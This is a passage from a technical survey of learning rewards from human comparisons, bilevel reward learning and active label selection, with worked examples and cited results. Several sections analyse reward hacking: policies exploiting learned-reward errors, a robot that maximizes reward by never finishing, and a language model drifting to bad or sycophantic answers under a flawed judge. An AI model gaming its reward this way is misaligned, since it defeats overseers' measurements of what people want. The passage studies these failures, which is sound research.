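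People may also not choose as the model assumes. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not crashed yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward so far, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer its segment. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones. In a grid-world task with human judges, this model predicted preferences better than the standard one and tended to produce better policies.

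### What unlimited data can determine

Even with unlimited data and a correct model of human choice, many different rewards can fit equally well. Suppose a learned reward adds 9 to each day on which the van breaks down and subtracts 10 from each day in repair. With γ = 0.9, the next day's penalty is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two changes cancel in every trajectory. Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect these errors, and the errors cause no regret. Such changes, called potential shaping, add γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, Karwowski and colleagues show that the occupancy polytope has S·(A − 1) dimensions, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, 10 of the 40 dimensions of reward space therefore have no effect on the ranking of policies.

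Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data leaves open.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards of transitions that cannot happen |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards of transitions the agent can never reach |
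| Comparisons without noise, fragments of any length | At least the overall scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards |
| All optimal policies | Every change that leaves exactly those policies optimal |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than noiseless ones. Suppose three trajectories have total rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the agent can either get the middle one for certain or take an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is better, with an average of 1.5. A learned reward with totals of 0, 1 and 1.5 makes the gamble worth only 0.75, less than the middle trajectory, but it gives the same order, so noiseless comparisons can't distinguish it from the true reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, people would choose the best trajectory over the middle one 88 percent of the time with the true reward, but only 62 percent with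 the learned one. Skalse and colleagues caution that distinguishing rewards this way depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing each pair many times.

The first row of the table also assumes comparisons between segments of different lengths. Knox and colleagues, like much of the work they discuss, compare segments of equal length, and they prove that the standard model fitted to such comparisons can fail when trajectories vary in length. Suppose a robot's true reward is −1 for every step until it finishes a task. Adding 2 to the reward for each step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, but the robot now gets 1 per step and maximizes its total reward by never finishing.

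Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent plans in the environment where the data were collected, because the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies there. This no longer holds if the dynamics change. Even in the original environment, the ambiguity makes squared error in the reward a poor measure, since a large error may come entirely from shaping or scale.

### Small reward error with large regret

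Developers usually test a reward model on held-out data that resemble its training data. Suppose the true rewards of the two routes are (−2, −3) and 99 percent of the data come from route 1. A model that learns (−2, −1.9) has an average error of 0.011, but the planner takes route 2 and has a regret of 1. If 0.01 percent of the data come from route 2, the average error falls to 0.00011, but the regret is still 1.

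Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's average absolute error over the training data, relative to the range of the true reward. If the state–action pairs that a high-regret policy visits make up less than a fraction ε of the data, then there is a reward model with an error below ε under which that policy is optimal. This model can give those pairs the highest true reward and match the true reward on all others. If an environment has 1,000 bad policies that visit entirely different pairs, the pairs visited by at least one of them make up no more than 0.1 percent of the data, however developers collect it. The theorem does not show that training would find such a reward model.

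Many developers limit the damage by penalizing policies that move too far from a starting policy. The penalized optimum has a simple form:

```
new probability   ∝   starting probability · e^(λ · learned reward)
```

where λ is the optimization pressure. Suppose an agent starts by choosing among the three plans at random and then optimizes the weights (0.95, 1). Its true value is 0.887 at λ = 0, rises to 0.928 at about λ = 14, and falls towards 0.9 as λ grows and the agent settles on plan B. The learned value rises throughout. Karwowski and colleagues found a rise and then a fall in true value in 19.3 percent of their experiments on small simulated environments. They drew the true and proxy rewards at random, so the percentage says little about how often this happens with rewards learned from people.

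The penalty may not help if the starting policy rarely produces the bad behaviour. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that is trained against an automated judge and gives either one good answer or one of many bad ones. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the good answer and −1 for bad ones, the judge gives the bad ones +1, and the model initially gives a bad answer 0.1 percent of the time. The judge's mean squared error on the model's answers is only 0.004. After optimization, the model gives a bad answer 13 percent of the time at λ = 5 and 96 percent at λ = 10. In experiments on drafting clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the judge with labels on the original model's outputs did not prevent this kind of failure.

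Plan quality can also differ greatly when reward error is the same. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compared two ways of choosing which questions to ask people. In one of its two experiments, both methods estimated the reward weights equally poorly, but one led to the right path in nearly all of 200 trials after five questions, while the other still had a substantial average path error after eight.

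### When accurate rewards do bound regret

If the learned reward is within ε of the true one for every state and action, the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9. This follows from the bound given at the start for linear costs, because the total discounted visits of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ). A test on data measures average error, though, and converting it into a bound on regret requires coverage:

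```
regret  ≤  (C* + Ĉ)/(1 − γ)  ·  average absolute error on the data
```

C* is the share of time that the best policy spends on a state–action pair divided by that pair's share of the data, taken for the pair where this ratio is largest. Ĉ is the same quantity for the policy that the learned reward produces. In the two-route case with 99 percent of the data on route 1, Ĉ is 100 and C* is about 1.01. For a single choice, the bound is 101 × 0.011 = 1.11, close to the actual regret of 1. With equal data on both routes, the same model would have an average error of 0.55 and would fail the test. Ĉ is hard to use in practice because it depends on a policy that doesn't exist until the agent has optimized the learned reward.

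Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data include every state–action pair, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. How small it must be depends on the rarest pairs. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, for training with the penalty, regret is at most λ/2 times a coverage factor times the variance of the remaining reward error. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after optimization and its share of the labelled data. The optimization can use the learned reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. In the example at λ = 10, the factor is about 957 and the variance about 0.004, so the bound is 19, while the actual regret, including the penalty, is 1.6. Labelling the outputs that an optimized model would favour reduces the coverage factor.

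A better analysis can't remove this dependence altogether, because *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves, through a lower bound, that worst-case regret must depend on both coverage and how well the model class can approximate the reward. A particular problem may be much easier than the worst case. The lower bound is consistent with the uniform bound above, which assumes a small error everywhere.

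Other guarantees replace some of these conditions with assumptions about the policy or the labels. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds regret by a multiple of the root-mean-square error in the estimated long-run value of each action. The data need to cover only the best policy, but that policy must choose every action with at least some minimum probability. With four actions, a coverage ratio of 10, a minimum probability of 0.01, values up to 1, γ = 0.9 and a temperature (the weight on randomness) of 1, the multiple is about 630. The multiple grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero and the policy approaches always taking the best action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves regret bounds for an algorithm that keeps collecting comparisons as its policy changes, assuming that the reward is linear and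 that people follow the Bradley–Terry model.

A better measure of reward error can also help. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) remove the effects of potential shaping and scale from both rewards before measuring the distance between them. They prove that this distance is small if and only if worst-case regret is low, where the worst case is taken over all moves from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. By this standard (3, 0) is a bad estimate in the three-plan example, because it favours a move from B to C. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for an earlier measure, EPIC. Calculating the distance requires the true reward, so developers can use it to test a learning method in simulation but not to check a reward model trained on human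 comparisons.

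## Learning rewards through the policy they produce

Bilevel reward learning combines the two steps of ordinary reward learning, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy. An inner problem finds the best policy for the current reward, and an outer problem adjusts the reward so that this policy does well on a separate criterion. This is decision-focused learning where the prediction is a reward and the decision is a whole policy, though the outer criterion need not be regret.

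Sometimes the designer can measure the criterion directly. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that earns reward for bringing parts close to a workbench. The designer chooses where the bench stands and wants the arm to use little energy. The bench's position affects energy use only through the movements the arm learns.

### The optimal reward problem

Around 2010, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg asked which reward a designer should give an agent to best achieve the designer's own objective. That objective works well as the reward for a perfect planner, but a different reward can work better for a limited agent. The delivery van from earlier earns 3 a day on the rough road and 2 on the smooth one, but it often breaks down after a day on the rough road. A planner that looks only one day ahead takes the rough road and earns a discounted total of 18.4.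 If the designer lowers the rough road's reward to 1, the same planner takes the smooth road and earns 20, although the reward no longer matches what a day on the rough road is worth. In a grid-world simulation that Singh, Lewis and Barto published in 2009, an animal's fitness depended only on not being hungry, but the animal could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The best reward they found by search also took thirst into account.

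Later work replaced the search with gradients. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh trained a network to add an intrinsic reward to the environment's reward by differentiating the task score through the policy's update. This improved performance on most, but not all, of the video games and simulated robots they tested. In 2020, Yujing Hu and colleagues started from a shaping reward, a hand-written bonus meant to guide learning, and learned how much weight to give it in each situation. On simulated control tasks where the true reward was rare, their algorithms used helpful bonuses and either ignored harmful ones or made them helpful. In both studies the environment supplied the true score, so the outer criterion was exactly what the designer wanted.

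### The outer gradient

Let θ be the reward's parameters, π the policy's adjustable numbers, J(π, θ) the inner objective and F(π, θ) the outer criterion. The chain rule gives

```
dF/dθ   =  ∂F/∂θ  +  (dπ*/dθ)ᵀ · ∂F/∂π
```

The direct term, ∂F/∂θ, is the effect of the reward on the criterion with the policy held fixed. The rest is the response term, which combines how the policy changes with the reward and how that change affects the criterion.

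In the two-route instance, suppose the learned rewards are (−3, −2.5) and the planner gets a bonus of weight 1 for randomizing, so it takes route 1 on 38 percent of trips. Suppose also that the outer criterion is the true average reward. The true reward does not depend on the learned one, so the direct term is zero and the whole training signal comes from the response term. Raising route 1's learned reward increases the share of trips on route 1, and with it the true average reward, at a rate of 0.235.

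The difficult term is dπ*/dθ, because Wang and colleagues' formula for it inverts the curvature matrix ∂²J/∂π². In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) calculate that for a policy network with 2.6 million parameters, this matrix has about 7 trillion entries, which would fill 28 terabytes at four bytes each. Their graphics card had 11 gigabytes. Some methods avoid storing the matrix by only multiplying it with vectors, but each reward update then takes several passes through the policy's networks. In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) make the more basic objection that the formula normally assumes an inner problem with a single, well-behaved optimum, and the expected discounted reward does not in general have the required shape.

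### Penalties and closed forms

Shen and colleagues avoid the matrix by treating the policy as a free variable and charging it for being suboptimal. With f as the outer loss, they solve

```
minimize over θ and π:   f(π, θ)  +  λ · [ max over π' of J(π', θ)  −  J(π, θ) ]
```

The bracket is the regret of π measured by the learned reward. Its gradient in θ is simple:

```
[ expected discounted sum of ∂r/∂θ under the best policy for θ ]
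   −  [ the same sum under π ]
```

J is flat in π at the best policy, so a small change in θ changes the best value only through the rewards, and no second derivatives appear.

The two-route example shows how this recovers the response term when f is the true average cost. The best policy for the learned rewards takes route 1 on 37.75 percent of trips. With λ = 10, the true cost shifts the penalized policy slightly towards route 1, to 40.13 percent. The gradient with respect to route 1's learned reward is 10 × (0.3775 − 0.4013) = −0.238, and the exact value is −0.235. This calculation is a version of black-box differentiation with 1/λ as the shift h, because the penalized policy is optimal for the learned rewards plus 1/λ times the true rewards.

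In theory, a larger λ gives a more accurate gradient (−0.2352 at λ = 100), but it also multiplies the noise. If the algorithm estimates each share from 1,000 sampled trips, the standard error of the gradient is about 0.02 at λ = 1 and 2.2 at λ = 100, which is about nine times the gradient's magnitude.

Saxena and colleagues blame this trade-off for the amount of data that earlier penalty methods need. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Gaur and colleagues, gave the first bounds for policies with general parameters, on the order of ε^(−3) samples for an accuracy of ε. Halving ε thus takes eight times as much data. Saxena and colleagues reduce this to about ε^(−2), or four times as much, by using a formula for the best policy. With a bonus of weight τ for randomizing, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where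 Q is the action's long-run value. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

```
∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ   =   [ ∂Q(s, a)/∂θ − ∂V(s)/∂θ ] / τ
```

The derivative of Q is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients from that point on. An algorithm can therefore learn it like an ordinary value function, with the reward's gradient in place of the reward. The formula is exact only if the policy network can represent the best policy. Otherwise, an error remains even with unlimited data.

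All of these guarantees concern points where the outer gradient is close to zero, and such a point may not be the best reward. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) adds that most analyses assume an unconstrained inner problem. Those analyses don't establish that the results hold for an agent with constraints, such as a robot with a limit on its force.

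### PARL

If nobody can write down the true reward, the outer criterion has to come from human judgements. Chakraborty and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigns to people's recorded choices:

```
maximize over θ:   E[ log P_θ(recorded choice between trajectories 1 and 2) ]
                   with both trajectories drawn from the best policy for θ
```

Ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning maximizes the same log-probability and also collects new comparisons as the policy changes. But each reward update treats the collected trajectories as fixed, so it uses only the direct term. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this is the wrong objective, because changing the reward also changes which trajectories the policy will produce. Their response term averages the product of the log-probability and the gradient of how likely the policy is to produce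 the pair.

If the comparisons come from a fixed data set, the criterion does not depend on the policy. The response term is then zero, and under the Bradley–Terry model, bilevel learning reduces to fitting the reward and then optimizing it.

The algorithm, A-PARL, alternates several policy-gradient steps on the current reward with one update of the reward that includes both terms. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the outer gradient shrinks like 1/T over T reward updates. The proof assumes exact gradients, so it gives little information about how many trajectories or human comparisons the method needs. It also assumes a unique best policy with no flat directions around it. The two-route problem violates this assumption when there is no bonus for randomizing, because the best log-odds are then infinite and J levels off as the log-odds approach that limit.

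The experiments covered a simulated walking robot and two simulated arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. In place of a human judge, a program compared trajectories using the task's true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes added. The baselines were PEBBLE, a standard preference-based method, and PEBBLE combined with SURF, which adds unlabelled and artificially altered data. Averaged over five runs, A-PARL performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63 percent fewer samples to solve a task. After 500,000 steps, its arm opened the door, while PEBBLE's arm got stuck.

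The 63 percent gain is the largest, not a typical one. Chakraborty and colleagues also limited the extra data given to the SURF baseline and acknowledge that more could improve it significantly. They ran their method with first-order approximations of the gradient, which their convergence proof does not cover.

### Penalty methods on Atari games, and language models

Shen and colleagues use the same criterion with their penalty. At each step their algorithm, PBRL, finds an approximately best policy for the current reward, compares it with a second policy that it maintains, and updates the reward and the second policy together. They prove that a solution of the penalized problem nearly solves the bilevel one if λ is large enough. Halving the policy's permitted shortfall requires doubling λ, and the number of updates grows roughly in proportion to λ/ε. The theory covers finite sets of states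 and actions. They also propose a penalty that counts only the loss from a poor first action and assumes the best behaviour afterwards, which makes it strongly convex in the policy when there is a bonus for randomizing.

They compared PBRL with a baseline on three Atari games, using the game's score as the measure. The baseline, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a reward model and a policy side by side. On Seaquest, the two methods ended at about the same score, though the baseline was less stable during training. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, PBRL reached higher scores than the baseline, comparable to those of an agent trained on the true score. Three games are too few to show how often PBRL would outperform the baseline.

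The same paper points out a link to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose the policy gives a single response and pays a penalty of weight τ for moving away from a reference model. At the best policy, the reward of a response a satisfies

```
r(a)  =  τ · log[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]  +  a constant
```

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so substituting the formula for the reward into the outer loss removes the reward and leaves DPO's objective. The difference is that DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, while bilevel learning draws them from the current policy, so DPO doesn't account for how the policy changes the data. If the comparisons are fixed and the policy can take any form, DPO gives the same answer as fitting the reward first and then optimizing it exactly. This algebra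 for a nested problem is already widely used to train language models.

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) combines comparisons with expert demonstrations and reports better results than existing methods on robot control and language models. The method uses two kinds of human data, so outperforming a method that uses only one would not show that joint training helped.

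Saxena and colleagues tested their closed-form gradient on simulated walking and running robots. Each run used 500 comparisons, labeled by a program that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. Over five runs, their method earned more reward than the penalty method of Gaur and colleagues on both tasks. Two of the three researchers also worked on the penalty method, and the experiment did not compare either method with ordinary reward learning. They set τ to 100, which gave the response term a weight of one hundredth in the gradient. That weight multiplies discounted sums that can be large, so the term may still have mattered, but the experiment does not show how much.

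### New judgements or the response term

Bilevel training differs in two ways from fitting a reward to old data. It collects judgements of what the current policy does, and it accounts for how the policy will respond to the next change in the reward. New judgements help in the earlier case, where 99 percent of the data came from route 1 and the model learned the rewards (−2, −1.9), so the planner takes route 2. If people compare its new trips with old trips on route 1, they prefer route 1 about 73 percent of the time, and around 20 comparisons are enough to reveal the error. Refitting the model to these comparisons corrects the error without a term for how the policy responds.

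PEBBLE and the 2017 method also collect new comparisons during training, so their results against A-PARL and PBRL should reflect the response term more than the new data. But the algorithms differ in other ways, and the PARL experiments don't include a run of A-PARL without the response term. That run would be the most informative, since it would use the same code and the same number of comparisons.

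The response term may not always help. The criterion measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices, and a policy can make those choices easier to predict without getting better. Suppose the true gap between the two routes is 1, people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, and data are unlimited. The two trips in each comparison are drawn independently from the policy. If both trips use the same route, people choose at random and the loss is 0.693 whatever the learned gap. If the trips use different routes, the loss at the true gap is 0.582. The criterion therefore improves when the policy splits trips more evenly between the routes, which it does when the learned gap is smaller.

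| Weight of the bonus for randomizing | Method | Learned gap | Share on route 1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary, refitted on new data | 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 1 | Bilevel | 0.80 | 69% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary, refitted on new data | 1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 |
| 0.1 | Bilevel | 0.15 | 81% | 0.19 |

The ordinary method finds the true gap in both cases. The bilevel optimum understates it, more so for the sharper planner, because with the true gap that planner would almost never produce two different routes to compare. Practical systems lessen the problem by choosing which pairs to show people. For example, Saxena and colleagues pick pairs on which several reward models disagree. The bilevel criterion can still favour behaviour that is easy to judge.

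The reward model in this example can represent the true reward. If the model is wrong in some situations, the response term steers the policy away from those where the model predicts people's choices badly. This may keep the policy from exploiting the model's errors, but it may equally steer the policy away from good behaviour that people find hard to compare. We can't tell from PARL's gains, which come from tasks such as walking and opening doors, which effect was at work.

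### The outer criterion when the true reward is unknown

Chakraborty and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Saxena and colleagues ran robot and game experiments in which a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. They then scored the policies by that reward. When real people make the comparisons, researchers have no known true reward to score policies by. The comparisons are also the same evidence that ordinary reward learning uses, so the response term can change which parts of that evidence the reward model has to fit well, but it cannot add information about what people want.

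The criterion also depends on the assumed model of human choice. Knox and colleagues assume that people judge how far a segment's actions fall short of the best ones. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of every kind, this model identifies a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The standard model, based on total reward, lacks this guarantee. Under Knox and colleagues' model, predicting a person's choice requires knowing the best policy for the candidate reward, so the policy's response to the reward matters even when the comparisons come from a fixed data set. The objection in the table does not apply to the part of the gradient that comes from this response.

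Another assumption, made in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that people's feedback depends only on the trajectories they are shown, and not on the current reward or policy. Old comparisons then stay valid as the agent changes. But Chakraborty and colleagues motivate learning from comparisons with the idea from economics that people often don't know what they prefer until they see examples. If seeing the agent's behaviour changes people's standards, they may judge early and late comparisons by different standards, and the reward model would have to fit both.

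A designer could instead make the criterion the share of people who prefer the policy's behaviour to a fixed reference. This measures the quality of the behaviour more directly than the accuracy of the reward model does, and it would favour route 1 in the example above. It can still rank policies differently from their average reward. Suppose a policy can obtain a total reward of 3 for certain or take an even chance of 0 or 7, and the reference has a total of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, people prefer the certain outcome to the reference 95 percent of the time and the gamble 75 percent of the time, although the gamble's average reward is higher, at 3.5. Asking people about many different references would reveal more about the size of the rewards but would require more comparisons.

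## Choosing which labels to buy

Human comparisons, customer surveys and travel-time measurements all cost money, so a designer with a fixed budget has to decide which ones to collect. In active learning, an algorithm receives the features of a case and then decides whether to pay for its label. In contextual linear optimization, that label is the case's whole cost vector. Passive learning labels cases at random.

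In the earlier route example from Liu, only one route's cost depends on the feature x, which runs from 0 to 8, and the better route changes near x = 1. Above x = 4 the better route is already clear, so Liu recommends collecting labels between 0 and 2. If the cost is a straight line in x with constant noise, the standard formula for the variance of a regression line implies that n labels spread evenly from 0 to 2 give as precise an estimate of the cost at x = 1 as about 2.7n labels spread evenly from 0 to 8. If the cost is curved, distant labels can also pull the fitted line away from the right crossing point. The analyst doesn't know where the crossing is, however, and has to estimate it from the current model.

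### Distance to degeneracy

A cost vector is degenerate if more than one decision is optimal under it. The distance to degeneracy of a prediction ĉ is its distance from the nearest degenerate vector. El Balghiti and colleagues introduced the idea and gave a formula for polyhedral feasible sets:

```
ν(ĉ) = min over corners v other than w*(ĉ) of   ĉ·(v − w*(ĉ)) / ‖v − w*(ĉ)‖
```

The numerator is the predicted cost of corner v minus the predicted cost of the chosen decision. Dividing it by the distance between the two corners gives a distance in cost space.

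In the two-route instance, the corners are √2 apart and the predicted costs (3, 2.5) differ by 0.5, so the prediction is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, from the border where the decision changes. If the analyst is confident that the mean costs lie within 0.2 of the prediction, no label is needed, because every cost vector in that range leads to route 2. With a radius of 0.5, the range crosses the border and the label could change the decision. The true costs (2, 3) are 1.12 away from the prediction, so a radius of 0.2 would be overconfident, and skipping the label would leave the driver on the worse route.

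The nearest border may not be the one with the second-best decision. Suppose route A uses three road segments, route B replaces one of them, and route C uses three entirely different segments. As lists of zeros and ones, A differs from B in two entries and from C in six. If B's predicted cost is 0.5 above A's and C's is 0.7 above, the distances to their borders with A are 0.5/√2 = 0.35 and 0.7/√6 = 0.29. The border with C is closer because small errors on six segments can add up.

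### A margin-based algorithm

*Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for cases that arrive one at a time, with features but no costs. The algorithm buys labels only for cases near a border.

1. Buy labels for an initial set of cases and fit a model to them, using regret, SPO+, squared error or another training loss.
2. Process new cases in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping the model and the buying threshold b fixed within each batch.
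3. For each case, predict the costs and buy the label if the distance to degeneracy is below b.
4. At the end of the batch, calculate each candidate model's average loss over the whole batch, counting skipped cases as zero. Discard the candidates whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a slack s, and use the best one in the next batch.
5. Reset b and s for the new batch size, so that both shrink as the batches grow, and start again with an empty set of labels. Earlier labels affect later fits only through the list of surviving candidates.

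Counting the loss on skipped cases as zero does no harm when the training loss is regret and all surviving models make the same decision in those cases, because their regret is then the same. Squared error and SPO+ can differ between models that make the same decision, so for these losses the theory also requires the labelled cases to provide enough information about how the model behaves on all cases.

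For a batch of m cases, the slack shrinks roughly like m^(−1/2) and the threshold like m^(−1/4), so a batch 16 times as large has about half the threshold. The threshold shrinks like the square root of the slack because it has to cover the prediction error, which is assumed to be at most a multiple of √ε for a model with excess loss ε. Liu and colleagues also show that the distance formula needs to include only the corners neighbouring the chosen decision.

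### How many labels the rule saves

The savings depend on how often the best model's predictions lie near a border. Let Ψ(b) be the probability that one of these predictions is within distance b of degeneracy. Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm buys on average at most a fraction Ψ(2b) of the labels, as long as the current model stays within b of the best one. The bound uses 2b because the threshold and the prediction error each contribute up to b.

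A soft-margin condition assumes that near ties are rare:

```
Ψ(b) ≤ (constant · b)^κ     for every b > 0
```

This is the assumption Hu and colleagues made about near ties, with distance in place of the cost gap. A batch of m cases then needs on the order of m^(1−κ/4) labels. The table shows what this implies, ignoring logarithmic factors, if excess regret shrinks like T^(−1/2) after T cases under both active and passive learning.

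| Learning | Labels bought after T cases | Labels for an excess regret of ε | Increase in labels to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | T | ε^(−2) | 4 times |
| Active, κ = 1 | T^(3/4) | ε^(−3/2) | 2.8 times |
| Active, κ = 2 | T^(1/2) | ε^(−1) | 2 times |

Liu and colleagues prove that, when the algorithm trains directly on regret, it has the same bounds as passive learning for the same number of arriving cases. The proof assumes that regret is minimized exactly, and its conditions imply a gap in regret between the best models and the rest. They also give conditions under which the algorithm needs fewer labels, including the initial ones, than passive learning for the same guarantee. When the training loss is squared error, that guarantee is for squared error, and bounding regret requires a further step.

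Active learning needs some assumption of this kind about the features and noise to guarantee a better rate than passive learning, according to a 2006 result by Kääriäinen that Liu and colleagues cite. But passive learning also speeds up when near ties are rare. In the bounds of Hu and colleagues for a correct model with α = 1, two-stage training reaches an excess regret of ε with about 1/ε labels, fewer than the ε^(−3/2) in the second row. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't show that passive learning is better, but a fair comparison has to assume the same condition for both methods.

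The rule fails when there are exact ties. If two routes have equal mean costs in 5 percent of cases, the algorithm can keep buying labels for those cases indefinitely, even though both routes are equally good.

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on shortest paths and on personalized pricing, where a retailer pays for customer surveys. Each survey gives a noisy estimate of how likely the customer is to buy each item at each possible price. Suppose an item can be priced at 10 or 15. One customer's predicted probabilities of buying are 60 and 38 percent, so the expected revenues are 6 and 5.70. Another's are 90 and 20 percent, so the expected revenues are 9 and 3. The better price is clear for the second customer but not for the first, so the retailer should survey the first. Liu and colleagues report that the algorithm made better decisions on test data than passive learning did with the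 same number of labels.

### Disagreement in direction

Calculating the distance to degeneracy can be slow when the feasible set is complex. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no solver. In the paper's setting, the analyst has a finite list of candidate models and chooses each experiment from a fixed list of designs, such as types of patient.

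A label is useful if the candidate models disagree about it. Multiplying a prediction by a positive number never changes the decision, so Wan and colleagues scale every prediction to length 1 before comparing models:

```
disagreement(x) = max over remaining models h₁, h₂ of   ‖ h₁(x)/‖h₁(x)‖ − h₂(x)/‖h₂(x)‖ ‖
```

The algorithm picks each design with a probability proportional to this number. The table compares this rule with the usual one, which uses the plain distance between predictions. Two models predict the costs of the two routes in three kinds of weather.

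| Weather | Model 1 | Model 2 | Distance (share of tests) | Difference in direction (share of tests) | Regret of following the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | (3, 2.5) | (30, 25) | 35.1 (90%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Rain | (2.5, 3) | (3, 2.5) | 0.71 (2%) | 0.18 (27%) | 0.5 |
| Snow | (2, 3) | (0.5, 6) | 3.35 (9%) | 0.50 (73%) | 0 |

The models disagree about the route only in rain, where the usual rule places 2 percent of its tests and the directional rule places 27 percent. Because the directional rule ignores where the borders are, it still places most of its tests in snow, where the two directions differ but both favour route 1.

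After each experiment, the algorithm weights the result by the design's share of the population divided by its chance of selection. This importance weighting makes the average an unbiased estimate of each model's regret over the population. The algorithm then discards models whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a shrinking margin, and stops when the remaining models agree in direction on every design. The sampling rule doesn't need a solver, but calculating the models' regret does.

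The theory assumes that every prediction's distance to degeneracy, divided by the prediction's length, is at least some η > 0. For (3, 2.5), this ratio is 0.35/3.9, or about 0.09. Two models whose predictions point in similar directions then have similar regret, so the algorithm loses little by rarely testing designs where the directions agree. Excess regret shrinks like T^(−1/2) in the number of experiments T, the same rate as for passive learning. If every suboptimal model's regret also exceeds the best model's by at least α, then with high probability the algorithm eliminates all of them after a number of experiments roughly proportional to 1/α².

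Wan and colleagues prove that a method that selects experiments and models by squared error may never find the right decision. For example, suppose the mean costs of two routes are (2.4, 2.6), and two models predict (2.1, 2.9) and (2.7, 2.3). Both have a squared error of 0.18 from the mean, so more data will not separate them, but only the first leads to the right route. Their proof uses a case like this with only one possible experiment, so the advantage comes entirely from judging models by regret. They also give an example in which sampling by direction helps even when squared error determines which models are kept.

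### Experiments on diagnosis and text tasks

The first experiment used more than 60,000 patient records, grouped into 15 types. Each label indicated whether a patient had cardiovascular disease, which determines the cost of each possible diagnosis. The five candidate models had been trained on 10, 25, 50, 100 and 10,000 records. Wan and colleagues varied how much more a missed case costs than a false alarm, and ran 100 trials per method. The table gives the percentage by which the selected model's regret exceeded that of the best candidate.

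| Cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm | Direction, models judged by regret | Distance, models judged by regret | Direction, models judged by squared error | Distance, models judged by squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 10.27 | 10.45 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 2.43 | 18.15 | 16.07 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 22.51 | 21.74 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 22.02 | 22.49 |

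Most of the gain came from judging models by regret. Sampling by direction added about 2 to 4 points when a missed case cost at least five times as much as a false alarm. When models were eliminated by squared error instead, sampling by direction did slightly worse than sampling by distance at 11 of the 15 cost ratios tested. The experiment measures only how quickly new labels identify the best of five existing models, one of which had learned from at least 100 times as much data as the others. It doesn't show how many labels it takes to train a good model.

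The second experiment assigned five text tasks, such as summarizing and translating, to four language models. ChatGPT5 could take one task and the others two each. Human raters scored the outputs from 1 to 5 on 50 short texts, so the labels were ratings rather than preferences between two outputs. ChatGPT5 had the highest average score on four tasks, but the best plan gives it translation, where using its one slot raises the total score most. Giving it text extension instead, the next best choice, lowers the total by 0.57 points. Directional sampling with predictors judged by regret again led to the best decisions. Methods that judged predictors by squared error predicted the scores well but did not settle on the predictor that gave the best assignment.

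### When a wrong choice costs little

One might object that labels near a border have little value, since two decisions that nearly tie cost nearly the same. This is true if the true costs are near the border, but the algorithm only knows that the prediction is. In the two-route instance, the prediction is 0.35 from the border and the wrong choice costs 1. If the mean costs lie within r of the prediction, the most that the chosen decision w can lose to another corner v is

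```
r·‖v − w‖ − ĉ·(v − w)
```

The objection is stronger later in training. Since average regret grows with the square of the prediction error, the regret that more labels could remove at a confidence radius r is on the order of r². Halving the radius cuts that amount to about a quarter, so at some point another label costs more than the regret it would remove.

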